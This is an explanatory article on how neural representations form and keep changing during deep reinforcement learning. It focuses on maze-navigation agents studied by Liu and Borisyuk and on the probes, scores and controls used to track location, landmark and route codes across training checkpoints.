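# How representations develop during deep reinforcement learning, and why some keep changing after reward levels off

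## Agents, representations and what it means for training to converge

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a board game or a video game, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units (artificial neurons), so that later behaviour earns more reward. The units come to respond to particular things, such as a stretch of corridor, a threatened piece or a box that the agent is about to push, even though nobody specifies what they should respond to. Researchers use the term "representation" for a regular relation of this kind between a situation and the network's activity.

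During training, an agent's average reward usually climbs and then levels off, but some experiments show that learning can continue after that. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to find a hidden target in a small maze that sometimes had a shortcut. The network's activity went on separating one route from the other after performance had levelled off, a result they found "somewhat surprising" and did not explain. How much we can conclude from such a result depends on how we measure a representation and on what exactly has stopped changing when reward levels off.

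### The learning loop

The same maze agent shows the loop on a small scale. At each time step it receives an observation from twelve sight lines that fan out from its position, each returning the distance to the wall it meets and the colour of that wall. This gives the agent only a partial view of the maze. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image with a door in it, which could match many places, each of which may call for a different action. The network therefore keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at every step and that can hold information from earlier observations. It uses the observation and the hidden state to compute a probability for each of four actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, stay put). The agent takes one of these actions, which may change its position or heading, and then receives the next observation. An episode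 ends when the agent reaches the target, for a reward of 1, or after 200 steps. All other steps give a reward of 0.

The rule that assigns probabilities to actions is the policy, written π(a | o, h) for action a, observation o and hidden state h. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. Shorter paths to the target therefore give a higher return, even though the reward there is the same whenever the agent arrives. The value of a situation is the expected return from there if the agent keeps following its current policy. Because value depends on the policy, the same corner of the maze has a lower value for an agent that wanders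 than for one that heads straight for the target.

Many agents learn policy and value together. One branch of the network, the actor, outputs the action probabilities, and another, the critic, outputs a predicted value. In Liu and Borisyuk's agent, both branches take their input from a shared recurrent layer of 64 units, which holds the hidden state. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. A policy-gradient update adjusts the weights so that actions the agent has just tried become more probable if the outcome was better than the critic predicted and less probable if it was worse. The adjustment is larger when the outcome is further from the prediction. The critic learns to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and estimates of the return. Both kinds of learning change the layers that the two branches share.

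The actor and critic branches need different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared networks with networks in which the actor and critic had separate layers. For PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of video games with many generated levels, separation lowered the information about the current level by 20% in the actor's layers and raised it by 35% in the critic's. Separation also raised the information about the action the agent had just taken by 23% in the actor's layers and lowered it by 48% in the critic's. A shared layer serves both branches, so a change in its activity late in training may come from better value predictions, without any improvement in the choice of actions.

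### Representations in one unit and in a layer

The simplest case is a single unit. Researchers can record its activity as the agent moves around, then average it by position to make a spatial map. If the map shows high activity in the corridor and low activity everywhere else, the unit represents being in the corridor.

Other features appear only when several units are considered together. Suppose two units have activities (0.2, 0.3) or (0.8, 0.9) when the agent is about to take the left route, and (0.3, 0.2) or (0.9, 0.8) when it is about to take the right one. Each unit can be low or high on either route, but the second is larger when the agent is about to go left and the first is larger when it is about to go right. In a layer of 64 units, the activities at each moment of an episode form a point in a 64-dimensional space, and a feature may correspond to a direction or region in that space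 that no single unit reveals.

Liu and Borisyuk's formal definition covers both cases. It says that a layer of n units represents a feature if some function maps the units' activities to that feature. Because the definition sets no limit on the function, a layer that merely passed on the twelve wall distances would represent everything that can be calculated from them. Liu and Borisyuk consider it impractical to search for such a function and use narrower scores instead, such as how consistent a unit's spatial map is from one spot to the next.

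### Following a representation through training

Researchers trace a representation over time by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the network at chosen points in training. They run every copy on the same test episodes with learning switched off, record the activity of a layer, and compute one score per checkpoint. Plotting the scores and the return against training time shows whether the representation formed before, during or after the improvement in performance.

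Liu and Borisyuk used 36 checkpoints, with more of them early in training, when performance changed fastest. The agent saved at each checkpoint ran 100 episodes, starting from 50 preset positions and directions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed. An untrained agent moves at random until it happens to hit the target, and how long this takes varies by chance from agent to agent. To make the agents comparable, Liu and Borisyuk counted training from the point when an agent's episodes first averaged fewer than 180 of the 200 allowed steps, and trained for six million steps from there. Even the earliest checkpoint therefore comes from an agent that has learned something.

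The checkpoint schedule also limits what a study can find. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban for 250 million steps, but saved a checkpoint every million steps only for the first 50 million. These checkpoints are suited to studying when a representation appears, but they can't show what happens to it over the remaining 200 million steps.

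### Probes and their controls

Many of the scores come from probes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen feature from a network's activity while the network stays fixed. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the units' activity, using learned weights. If it predicts the agent's position well on episodes not used to train it, the layer contains information about position in an easily readable form.

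*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what can go wrong with that inference. The probe may compute the information itself instead of reading it from the layer. An agent's distances from the walls largely determine its position, so a flexible enough probe could compute position from a layer that only relays those distances. The probe may also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov discusses, measured memorisation by giving the probe randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

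The other weakness is that even a perfect probe may detect a feature the network doesn't use to produce its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data in which a property never varied, making it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to detect it. The same weakness applies to newer models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the caution that a successful probe doesn't show whether the model depends on the information.

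One common control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban, using probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would step onto it and, if so, from which side it would next do so. Their smallest probes, with only 160 parameters, predicted this far better from the network's activity than from the board itself, so the agent's network had evidently done some of the computation.

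A second control is an untrained network with random weights. Belinkov reports several studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from such networks, so a trained network's score means little without an untrained network's score for comparison. This control is especially important in mazes, because neighbouring positions produce similar views, and even random weights tend to turn similar views into similar activity. Patches of apparent location tuning can therefore exist before any learning.

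Neither comparison shows that the network uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers alter the activity along the direction the probe has found, or erase the feature, and check whether behaviour changes as expected. In language models, Giulianelli and colleagues improved the handling of grammatical agreement by altering activity in this way, while Elazar and colleagues removed features that probes had read easily and found that performance did not necessarily fall much. Interventions also need a control, since a large enough change in any direction may disrupt an agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore compared their probes' directions with random ones of similar size, which sometimes produced the target behaviour too, but much less often. The result of an intervention applies only to the checkpoint tested, because a feature may be readable long before the network uses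 it.

### Four things called convergence

Saying that training has converged can mean that the return has stopped rising, or that the agent's preferred action in each situation, its action probabilities, or its weights have stopped changing. In a fixed environment, constant weights guarantee constant action probabilities, which in turn guarantee constant preferred actions and expected return. But the preferred actions and expected return can stay constant while the probabilities change, and the probabilities can stay constant while the weights change.

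A toy network makes the gaps visible. Take a junction from which the left and right paths both reach the target in exactly ten steps. One hidden unit has an activity equal to a weight w₁, and the output is z = w₁ × w₂. The probability of going left is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here are four checkpoints of this network:

| Checkpoint | w₁ (the unit's activity) | w₂ | Probability of left | Preferred action | Expected return (γ = 0.99) |
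|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | left | 0.90 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | left | 0.90 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | left | 0.90 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 0.12 | right | 0.90 |

The return, shown in the last column, stays the same from A to D, so it doesn't reflect any of the other changes. From A to B, the weights change and the unit's activity doubles, but the policy stays the same because the second weight cancels the change in the first. From B to C, the action probabilities change but the preferred action doesn't. From C to D, the preferred action changes, which doesn't affect the return because both paths are equally long.

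Whether the step from A to B counts as a change in the representation also depends on the score. With a score based on raw activity, the doubling would count. Liu and Borisyuk rescale every spatial map to a mean of zero and a variance of one before comparing maps, so doubling alone would not affect their results.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured changes of this kind in full-sized agents. For two policies π and π′ in a situation s, they define the amount of change as

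W = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|,

that is, the share of probability that has moved from some actions to others. Between checkpoints B and C in the table W is 0.15. If the agent always takes its preferred action, W is 1 where the preference has flipped and 0 where it has not, and its average over situations is the fraction of situations with a flip. Schaul and colleagues studied agents that play Atari games by predicting the return of each action and taking the highest. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of situations. More than 50 practitioners had answered an informal survey on how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median guess was 1,000. In the game Pong, late in training, when performance was stable and arguably optimal, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions.

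Part of the reason is that the network uses the same weights for every situation. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how an update computed from a small batch of experience also shifts the network's outputs for situations outside the batch. The Atari figures do not carry over directly to actor-critic agents like the one in the maze, because an agent that always takes the highest-valued action can switch actions after a tiny change in its predictions, whereas the same change would barely move a set of action probabilities. But the figures do show that an agent's behavior can change constantly while its return stays flat for a long time.

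### When a change in behaviour looks like a change in the code

The most serious difficulty in following representations is specific to agents. A network that classifies photographs can receive the same photographs at every checkpoint. An agent produces its own inputs by moving. The probability of a whole trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode, is

p(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₖ T(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ) π(aₖ | sₖ),

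where T describes how the environment responds to an action. The policy π is one of the factors, so a new policy means new trajectories and new observations. Identical starting positions do not prevent this, because the paths diverge after the first different action.

Suppose that, throughout training, a unit has an activity of 1 when a wall is directly ahead and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the agent faces the wall half the time it is in a particular corner, so the unit's average activity there is 0.5. Later, the agent passes through the same corner with its back to the wall, and the average drops to 0. The unit's spatial map has changed, and so will most scores computed from it, even though its response to any given input is the same. The hidden state complicates the comparison further, because two agents in the same spot with the same view may still differ in activity if they arrived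 by different paths.

Liu and Borisyuk dealt with the problem by recording one agent's actions and feeding the same actions and resulting observations through every network, so that any remaining difference had to come from the networks. However, this means each network processes episodes that its own policy might never produce. They noticed that representations could weaken under these conditions and warned that some might become undetectable, so they recommend also looking at an agent under its own policy.

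Prescribing the agent's actions helps less when the feature itself depends on the agent's behaviour. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues could label a square only after the episode ended, when they knew whether the agent had stepped onto it. As an agent improves, its movements may become more regular and its future steps easier to predict, which alone could raise a probe's score. Forcing the agent along a recorded path would keep the labels constant, but they would then describe that path, which may differ from the one the agent would have taken.

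## A maze agent that encodes location first and the landmark later

Liu and Borisyuk modelled their shortcut maze on a test of human navigation, the Dual Solutions Paradigm. An experimenter leads participants around a maze several times along a fixed route, then asks them to find their way to objects they have passed. Some people retrace the route, while others cut through the middle. Where people live may affect which they do. *Effects of home environment structure on navigation preference and performance* (Barhorst-Cates, Meneghetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared people from Padua, an Italian city with winding streets, with people from Utah, where Salt Lake City has a regular street grid. The Padua participants knew more accurately where places lay in their city and country, made better use of nearby cues, and were more likely to use strategies that involved shortcuts. Liu and Borisyuk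 represented this contrast with a single number, the probability p that a shortcut is open.

### The maze and the agents' performance

The arena is a square with sides of 300 units. A long wall separates a corridor, 50 units high, from the rest of the maze. The target lies in the corridor, in the top-right corner of the arena. Each episode starts with the agent somewhere below the corridor, facing a random direction. One entrance to the corridor is always open but lies on the longer path. In some episodes, a purple wall blocks the shortcut into the corridor. All other walls are white, so the purple wall is the only coloured landmark, and it is absent whenever the shortcut is open. The agent's sight lines register only walls, so it can't see the target.

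Each agent trains with a fixed p. The purple wall is present in 90% of episodes at p = 0.1 but only 20% at p = 0.8, so an agent trained with a higher p gets more practice with the shortcut and less exposure to the landmark.

A forward step covers 10 units and a turn covers 0.2 radians, so crossing the arena takes 30 steps and a half turn takes about 16. An agent can save the steps needed to look back and check whether the shortcut is open if it remembers what it has seen. The network can keep such memories in its recurrent layer, and all of Liu and Borisyuk's scores come from this layer.

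Agents were tested separately with the shortcut open and closed at each checkpoint. With it closed, all agents soon learned to reach the target about as fast as possible. The p = 0.1 agents learned this slightly sooner than the others, probably because the shortcut was closed in most of their training episodes. Using the shortcut took longer to learn. After two million training steps, agents with p = 0.8 took it in about 90% of open episodes. By the end of training, at six million steps, agents with p of 0.3 or more took it nearly every time it was open, while those with p = 0.1 took it only about half the time.

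Raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 took agents from using the shortcut half the time to using it nearly always, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 hardly changed the final result. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that agents may need a critical amount of experience with the shortcut. The shortcut also contributes little to the average reward when it is rarely open. If taking it saves 20 steps, an agent that goes from never using it to using it whenever it is open shortens its average training episode by 16 steps at p = 0.8, but by only 2 steps at p = 0.1. A learning curve averaged over all episodes could therefore look flat at p = 0.1 while the agent was still learning an important part of the task.

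### How the location score works

To measure how strongly a unit's activity depended on location, Liu and Borisyuk turned its spatial map into a single number. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent through the 100 test episodes under its own policy, recording its position and the unit's activity at every time step.
2. Divide the arena into a 30 by 30 grid. Give each cell an average of all the recorded activities, weighted by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve so that activity recorded close to the cell counts most.
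3. Standardise the map to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
4. Slide a window of 5 by 5 cells across the map, compute the standard deviation of the 25 values at each of the 676 possible window positions, and average the results.

Liu and Borisyuk call the result the "mean local variance", although it averages standard deviations. A smooth map, in which neighbouring cells have similar average activity, gets a low score, and a speckled map gets a high one. A wider Gaussian smooths every map and so lowers its score, but Liu and Borisyuk do not state the width they used.

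Averaged over units, the score fell sharply early in training and then levelled off. It followed almost the same course as the episode length with the shortcut closed, and the two measures were correlated at every value of p. Shortcut use kept improving after that. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that stable location codes are crucial for basic navigation but not sufficient for more advanced strategies. The claim that they are not sufficient follows fairly directly from the timing, but a correlation is not enough to show that they are crucial, because smooth maps could also be a by-product of learning to navigate. A more direct test would be to disrupt the units with smooth maps and check whether the agent gets lost.

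The kind of location code the score can detect also matters. Here are the scores for three invented maps and how much a unit's activity would reveal about the agent's position in each. The calculation assumes the agent is equally likely to be in any cell and the unit's activity always equals the value on the map.

| Map | Location score (lower is smoother) | Information about position |
|---|---|---|
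| Low in the left half, high in the right half | 0.14 | 1 bit |
| Low and high in alternating cells, like a chessboard | 1.00 | 1 bit |
| Rising evenly from the left edge to the right edge | 0.16 | 4.9 bits |

The score measures smoothness, and a unit can carry a lot of information about location without having a smooth map. For each of the first two maps, knowing the unit's activity rules out half the cells, but their scores are nearly as far apart as possible. In the rising map, the activity narrows the position to one column out of 30, yet this map scores slightly worse than the one that only separates left from right.

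A unit can also have a smooth map while encoding location only weakly. A real unit's activity varies at any one position, because the agent may face different ways or remember different things. Averaging removes this variation, so a unit whose activity varies widely at every position can still have a smooth map. Standardising removes the size of the differences between positions, so a unit whose activity barely depends on location can score as well as one whose activity depends on it strongly.

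In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a simulated T-shaped maze and separately measured spatial information, in bits, and coherence, the local smoothness of the maps. Units in recurrent agents with a restricted view carried more spatial information than units in agents without a recurrent layer. They also carried more than units in recurrent agents that could see the whole maze and so had less need to remember their surroundings.

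The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. Place cells are brain cells that fire mainly when an animal is in particular locations. *Dynamic Grouping of Hippocampal Neural Activity During Cognitive Control* reports that recorded place cells with higher firing rates tended to have smoother maps but lower information content. Smoothness also agreed better than information content did with an intuitive judgement of how clear a cell's map was. This gives some support to Liu and Borisyuk's score, which they designed to capture how consistent and interpretable a map looks.

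The result is therefore best read as evidence that the average map became smooth early and did not get much smoother afterwards. Some of the smoothing may come from the agent moving more regularly. The curve has no baseline from untrained networks, so it can't show how much location tuning came from the random initial weights.

### The earlier water maze experiment

*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) had already described a similar early plateau in a simpler task. In the original Morris water maze, a rodent swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform, and over repeated trials it learns to use cues around the pool. The simulated version is a square arena the same size as the shortcut maze, with an invisible platform in the south-east corner. In the variant Liu and Borisyuk studied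 most, the only landmark is a small poster on the north wall.

These agents had 16 units per layer and trained for three million steps. Early on, many circled the arena at a fixed distance from the walls, which eventually brought them to the platform. Later they more often headed straight for it, or tried the nearest corner first and changed course if it was the wrong one. Liu and Borisyuk tracked these changes at eight checkpoints, roughly 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 million steps into training. They recorded units in the first layer of the actor branch, just after the recurrent layer.

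Their maps worked differently too. The value at grid point i was

aᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ zⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ/20),

where zⱼ is the unit's activity at time step j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the grid point and the agent's position at that step, and N is the total number of time steps. They then subtracted the map's mean. Because the formula divides by N everywhere, and not by the sum of the weights at each grid point, places where the agent spends more time contribute more. A unit with a constant activity of 1 would produce a map of where the agent had been. This may be part of the reason why the circular paths of some agents were visible in their units' maps, a dependence on behaviour that Liu and Borisyuk point out themselves.

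The location score was high when areas of above-average and below-average activity formed separate, compact patches. For every pair of grid points with the same sign, Liu and Borisyuk multiplied the two values and gave the product more weight if the points were close together. They added up these weighted products and divided by the sum of the squared values over the whole map. Despite the different formula, this score also measures how a map is arranged rather than how much information it contains.

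A second score measures sensitivity to direction. It treats a unit's above-average activity at each heading as an arrow pointing that way, averages the arrows, and takes the length of that average. It does the same for below-average activity, then averages the two lengths. A unit that responds to one heading gets a long average arrow, while the arrows of a unit that responds to several evenly spaced headings largely cancel out. Late in training, agents with higher direction scores tended to navigate directly to the platform more often. The location score was less closely linked to direct navigation, perhaps because the platform never moved and an agent could do well by knowing which way was south-east.

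Both scores changed little after about one million steps, while the agents' strategies continued to improve. Liu and Borisyuk took this to mean that representations form fairly early and that the network then learns to use them better. This interpretation has some support from agents with an additional training task, such as naming the wall they were facing or the quarter of the arena they were in. These tasks strengthened the location and direction codes and improved final performance, though they slowed early learning. But an additional task changes many weights at once, so the better performance may not have come from the codes that the scores measured.

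Only two checkpoints came after the one at a million steps, which weakens the evidence for the plateau. But a similar result in the shortcut maze, with more checkpoints, a larger network, and a different layer and score, makes it more credible that location maps form early in this kind of agent. Scores for location and direction alone provide less support for the broader claim that representations in general form early. Other features may develop later, and even the location maps can change without getting smoother.

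### Changes in the maps beneath a flat score

In the shortcut study, Liu and Borisyuk looked for such changes by sorting the maps by shape. They pooled the spatial maps of all units from every agent, value of p and checkpoint, and applied k-means clustering. This method treats each map as a list of 900 numbers. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each map to the nearest one, replaces each centre with the average of its maps, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They chose 12 clusters because this gave distinct centres they could interpret. Repeated runs produced the same main features.

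The 12 centres formed six pairs, each a pattern and its approximate reverse. For example, one centre might show high activity in the corridor and low elsewhere, while its partner showed the opposite. The two patterns in a pair were about equally common, which makes sense because later layers can use a fall in activity as easily as a rise. Two pairs marked the corridor, one marked the corridor and the entrance on the long path, two marked the corner with the target, and the last resembled an edge detector.

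Early in training, the most common maps were those with the clearest focus on the target's corner. Their share then fell, and maps that included the long-path entrance became more common. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that a unit marking the target is useful while an agent is first learning where to go, but that once it knows the routes, the target's exact position matters less than recognising where to turn into the corridor.

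The location score could not have shown this change, because the clusters covered largely similar ranges of scores, and each contained both smooth and noisy maps. If a unit switches from a smooth map of the target's corner to an equally smooth map of the entrance, the average score stays the same.

Liu and Borisyuk describe the shift from corner to entrance over training as a whole, so their description doesn't show how much of it happened after the score levelled off. Some of the cluster frequencies settled early. The frequencies also describe a population, so they don't show whether individual units moved from the corner to the entrance, or whether some units lost their corner maps while others acquired entrance maps. A change in the agents' paths could also have moved some maps from one cluster to another.

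### The landmark score and its early dip

Liu and Borisyuk could remove the purple wall from the maze. To measure a unit's landmark sensitivity, they made one spatial map from the 50 test episodes with the shortcut closed and another from the 50 with it open, then took the absolute difference between the two. They took a score above 21 to mean that the maps were clearly distinct. The maps also show where in the maze the difference arises, which a comparison of the unit's average activity in the two kinds of episode would not.

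In most agents, landmark sensitivity fell at first, while the location maps became smoother, and rose again later. The dip was smallest at p = 0.1 and deeper at higher p, so for a while the agents that met the purple wall most often had the highest sensitivity scores. By the end of training the order had reversed, and agents with high p scored highest even though they had met the wall least often.

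"Landmark later" is therefore a simplification. The agents already had some sensitivity to the wall at the first checkpoint, and it dipped before recovering and growing further. That growth was closely tied to behaviour. Agents that used the shortcut almost every time it was open reached an average score of about 23, whatever their p. The p = 0.1 agents, which still missed the shortcut about half the time, stayed lower.

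Liu and Borisyuk infer that frequent exposure helps preserve a representation of the landmark, but that a strong representation depends more on using the landmark to navigate. An agent that uses the shortcut needs to distinguish an open shortcut from a closed one, because walking up to a closed one wastes time. The distinction makes no difference to an agent that takes the long path in every episode.

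Liu and Borisyuk also use the reversal to make a prediction about people. The p = 0.1 agents represent residents of Salt Lake City, and the p = 0.8 agents represent residents of Padua. Among people with little navigation experience, those from Salt Lake City should know landmarks better than those from Padua, and among experienced navigators the reverse should be true. Barhorst-Cates and colleagues did not focus on how much experience their participants had, so their results don't test this. Liu and Borisyuk propose following people over time, and they stress that extrapolating from artificial networks to human navigation is rough.

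The cause of the dip is less clear. Liu and Borisyuk hypothesise that the network mostly learns basic navigation at first, and only later develops different strategies for open and closed episodes. This fits the timing, since a network that initially passes on colour information might lose some of it while learning skills that work whether or not the wall is purple. They attribute the smaller dip at p = 0.1 to greater exposure to the landmark, but exposure cannot be the whole explanation. At p = 0.2 the wall is present in 80% of episodes, only slightly fewer than at p = 0.1, yet the dip looked more like those at p = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

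Part of the dip could also come from the measurement. Two maps made from different episodes will differ by chance, even for a unit that ignores the landmark. These chance differences should be large early in training, when agents wander and the maps are rough, and shrink as the maps become smoother. That would lower the landmark score at the same time Liu and Borisyuk saw it fall. Noise alone doesn't readily explain why the dip was deeper at higher p, but it could account for some of the fall in every group. Comparing two maps from closed episodes would show how large the chance differences are at each checkpoint.

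Interpreting the later rise poses a more serious problem, because the agent's behavior, as well as the wall, can differ between open and closed episodes. An agent that has learned the shortcut takes it when it is open and goes round by the entrance when it is closed. It therefore passes through the same places facing different ways, and reaches the corridor with different memories. If a unit responds only to the agent's heading, its open and closed maps will be similar while the agent always uses the long path. Once the agent starts using the shortcut, the maps will differ, and the unit's landmark score will rise even though the unit has never responded to the wall. This may explain some of the correlation between landmark sensitivity and shortcut use.

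Even if an agent behaved identically in both conditions, opening the shortcut would both remove the purple colour and reveal a more distant wall through the gap, so a unit that responds only to distance could also score highly. To isolate the response to the landmark, one could record an agent's path below the corridor and replay it through each checkpoint twice, once with the shortcut closed by the purple wall and once with it closed by a white wall.

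## A route code that keeps growing after the maze agent has levelled off

The location and landmark scores describe one unit at a time. Liu and Borisyuk also looked at the recurrent layer as a whole and found that its activity differed according to the route the agent was about to take. In agents trained with the shortcut open 80% of the time (p = 0.8), this route code kept growing after shortcut use had levelled off. Whether that counts as learning without improvement depends on what the route-code score measures and how flat performance was.

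### Finding routes in the layer's activity

At each time step of the 100 test episodes, the layer's 64 units produced a list of 64 numbers. Liu and Borisyuk reduced each list to two numbers with UMAP, a method that mostly keeps neighbouring points close together. They sorted the resulting points into four groups by k-means clustering, then plotted where the agent had been for each group.

Neither UMAP nor k-means received any information about the maze, yet in well-trained agents the groups often matched parts of a journey. They most clearly separated moments in the corridor from moments below it. Moments from long-path episodes also often fell in a different group from moments in shortcut episodes.

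Pictures like this are useful for spotting a pattern but unreliable for measuring it, because UMAP can distort distances and k-means returns four groups whether or not the data contain four. To measure it, Liu and Borisyuk went back to the full 64 numbers and sorted the time steps by the route the agent took in that episode. The "pre-entrance" set contains the moments below the corridor before the agent used the long-path entrance, and the "pre-shortcut" set contains those before it used the shortcut. Two further sets contain the moments in the corridor after each route. Because only the route matters, an agent that ignores an open shortcut adds its steps to the pre-entrance set.

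Liu and Borisyuk concentrated on one of the six possible pairs of sets, pre-entrance and pre-shortcut, because the distance between these two grew most during training and correlated best with shortcut use. The pair is also a natural choice because the agent visits many of the same positions before either route. But since they picked the pair with the largest increase, they can't treat the size of that increase as typical of the layer.

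### How the distance score works

The score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two clouds of points are. Each point in the smaller set gets a different partner from the larger set, and the partners are the ones that make the total distance W̃ as small as possible. Points without a partner do not count. The score is

W = W̃/(N·D),

where N is the number of pairs and D is the largest distance between any two points in the whole activation space. W is therefore the average distance between partners, as a fraction of the largest distance anywhere.

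In a layer with a single unit, activity might be 0 and 1 at two moments before the entrance and 3 and 4 at two moments before the shortcut. Pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 4 gives a total distance of 6. The largest distance is 4, so W = 6/(2·4) = 0.75. If all activity doubles, the sets become {0, 2} and {6, 8}. The total distance is then 12 and the largest distance is 8, so W = 12/(2·8), which is still 0.75. Uniform growth in activity therefore can't explain a rise in the score.

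Uneven growth in the recurrent layer's activities could make small differences expand relative to the largest one. The layer is a gated recurrent unit, which keeps every activity between −1 and 1. If the weights feeding it grow, activities near those limits can barely change, while those near zero still can.

The score can also change while the network's responses before the two routes stay the same. Suppose the same agent has an activity of 8 at some moment in the corridor. D is then 8, and W falls to 6/(2·8) = 0.375. If corridor activity later drops to 4, W returns to 0.75, although nothing has changed below the corridor.

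W also depends on the number of points in each set. If the activities are 0 and 4 before the entrance and a single 4 before the shortcut, the two 4s are paired and W is 0. If the agent starts taking the shortcut twice as often, the pre-shortcut set becomes {4, 4}, the second 4 is paired with the 0, and W rises to 4/(2·4) = 0.5. Some of the rise early in training could come from this, because agents that are only starting to use the shortcut have a small pre-shortcut set.

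### How flat was performance?

The route score rose steadily through training, whereas landmark sensitivity dipped before it grew. The route score was also higher in agents that used the shortcut more. At p = 0.8, shortcut use levelled off near 90% at about two million steps, but the route score kept rising. Liu and Borisyuk had found the opposite order in the water maze, where location and direction scores settled after about a million steps while the agents' strategies kept improving.

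The p = 0.8 agents were still improving slightly during the plateau, however. By six million steps they were taking nearly every open shortcut, up from 90%. This would have little effect on the return. Suppose the target is 30 steps away by the shortcut and 50 by the long path, and γ = 0.99. The discounted reward is then 0.74 by the shortcut and 0.61 by the long path, so going from 90% to 100% shortcut use at p = 0.8 raises the average return from 0.702 to 0.713. That increase is easy to miss on a learning curve, but it still gives the training algorithm something to improve.

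Shortcut use is also a coarse measure, because an agent that walks straight to the gap and one that turns aside on the way both count as having used the shortcut. The agent can't turn and move forward in the same step, so every needless turn delays the reward. In the example, removing one turn from the 30-step path raises its return by 1%. In their water maze paper, Liu and Borisyuk point out that their agents have no time penalty and gain from speed only through the expected long-term reward. That may be a weaker pressure than the one on a swimming animal, but weak pressure can still change a network over four million steps.

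The 90% may also hide differences between agents: every agent may have missed one open shortcut in ten, or most may have mastered the shortcut while a few hardly used it. If one of those few learned the route at four million steps, the average route score could rise even though no agent's code had grown after its own performance levelled off. Plotting each agent's route score separately, from the point where its own shortcut use stopped rising, would show whether this happened.

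Liu and Borisyuk's term for the late policies, "near-optimal", is therefore more accurate than "converged". Most of the improvement in behaviour came before two million steps, but the route code may have kept growing partly because a little improvement remained.

### Ruling out changes in what the agent sees

A rising route score could also reflect a change in what the agent sees before each route. The purple wall is present only when the shortcut is closed, and an agent can't take a closed shortcut, so the wall never appears in the pre-shortcut set. The agent's skill affects how often the wall appears in the pre-entrance set. The table shows how the 100 test episodes, half with the shortcut open and half with it closed, divide if the agent always reaches the target.

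| Shortcut use when open | Pre-shortcut episodes | Pre-entrance episodes | Pre-entrance episodes with the purple wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 67% |
| 90% | 45 | 55 | 91% |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

As the agent improves, the wall distinguishes the sets more reliably, so a network that only registered purple would get a higher route score with no change in its weights. Liu and Borisyuk raise this objection themselves. They see the late growth at p = 0.8 as evidence against it, because the agents' visual input should have been stable once their behaviour was. The table mostly supports them, since the share of pre-entrance episodes with the wall has little room to grow after shortcut use reaches 90%.

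They also recalculated the score from open episodes only, which removes the purple wall from both sets. The score still rose with shortcut use, so the sight of the wall can't fully explain the rise. But the comparison becomes more unbalanced as agents improve. At 90% shortcut use, the 50 open episodes divide into 45 before the shortcut and 5 before the entrance, and at 100% there are no pre-entrance episodes left to compare. Because the score leaves out points without partners, the few pre-entrance moments pair with the most similar ones in a much larger set. This tends to lower the score, which makes a rise more convincing. But the 5 episodes may be unusual. If a skilled agent takes the long path mainly when it starts close to the entrance, a difference between routes is partly a difference in position.

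The stronger control holds behaviour constant by replaying one agent's recorded actions through every network, again with the shortcut open. Liu and Borisyuk chose an agent that used the shortcut about 60% of the time, so about 30 of the 50 episodes lead to the shortcut and 20 to the entrance. The routes still became easier to tell apart as training went on. Because the two sets of episodes have the same sizes and positions at every checkpoint, this growth must come from changes in the networks.

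This doesn't show that all the growth after two million steps also came from the networks. Liu and Borisyuk base their argument for late growth on the p = 0.8 agents following their own policies, and present the replayed paths as evidence of growth over training in general. The most direct evidence that the late growth came from the networks would be a rise on the replayed paths between two and six million steps, in agents whose own shortcut use had stopped changing.

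### What the code may be a code for

Replaying the same paths at every checkpoint makes the checkpoints comparable, but the two routes still differ. An agent going to the entrance faces different directions from one going to the shortcut, and near the end it passes through places the other never visits. It has also seen different things along the way, which the recurrent layer can retain. A network that only became better at encoding heading, position or recent views would therefore get a higher route score.

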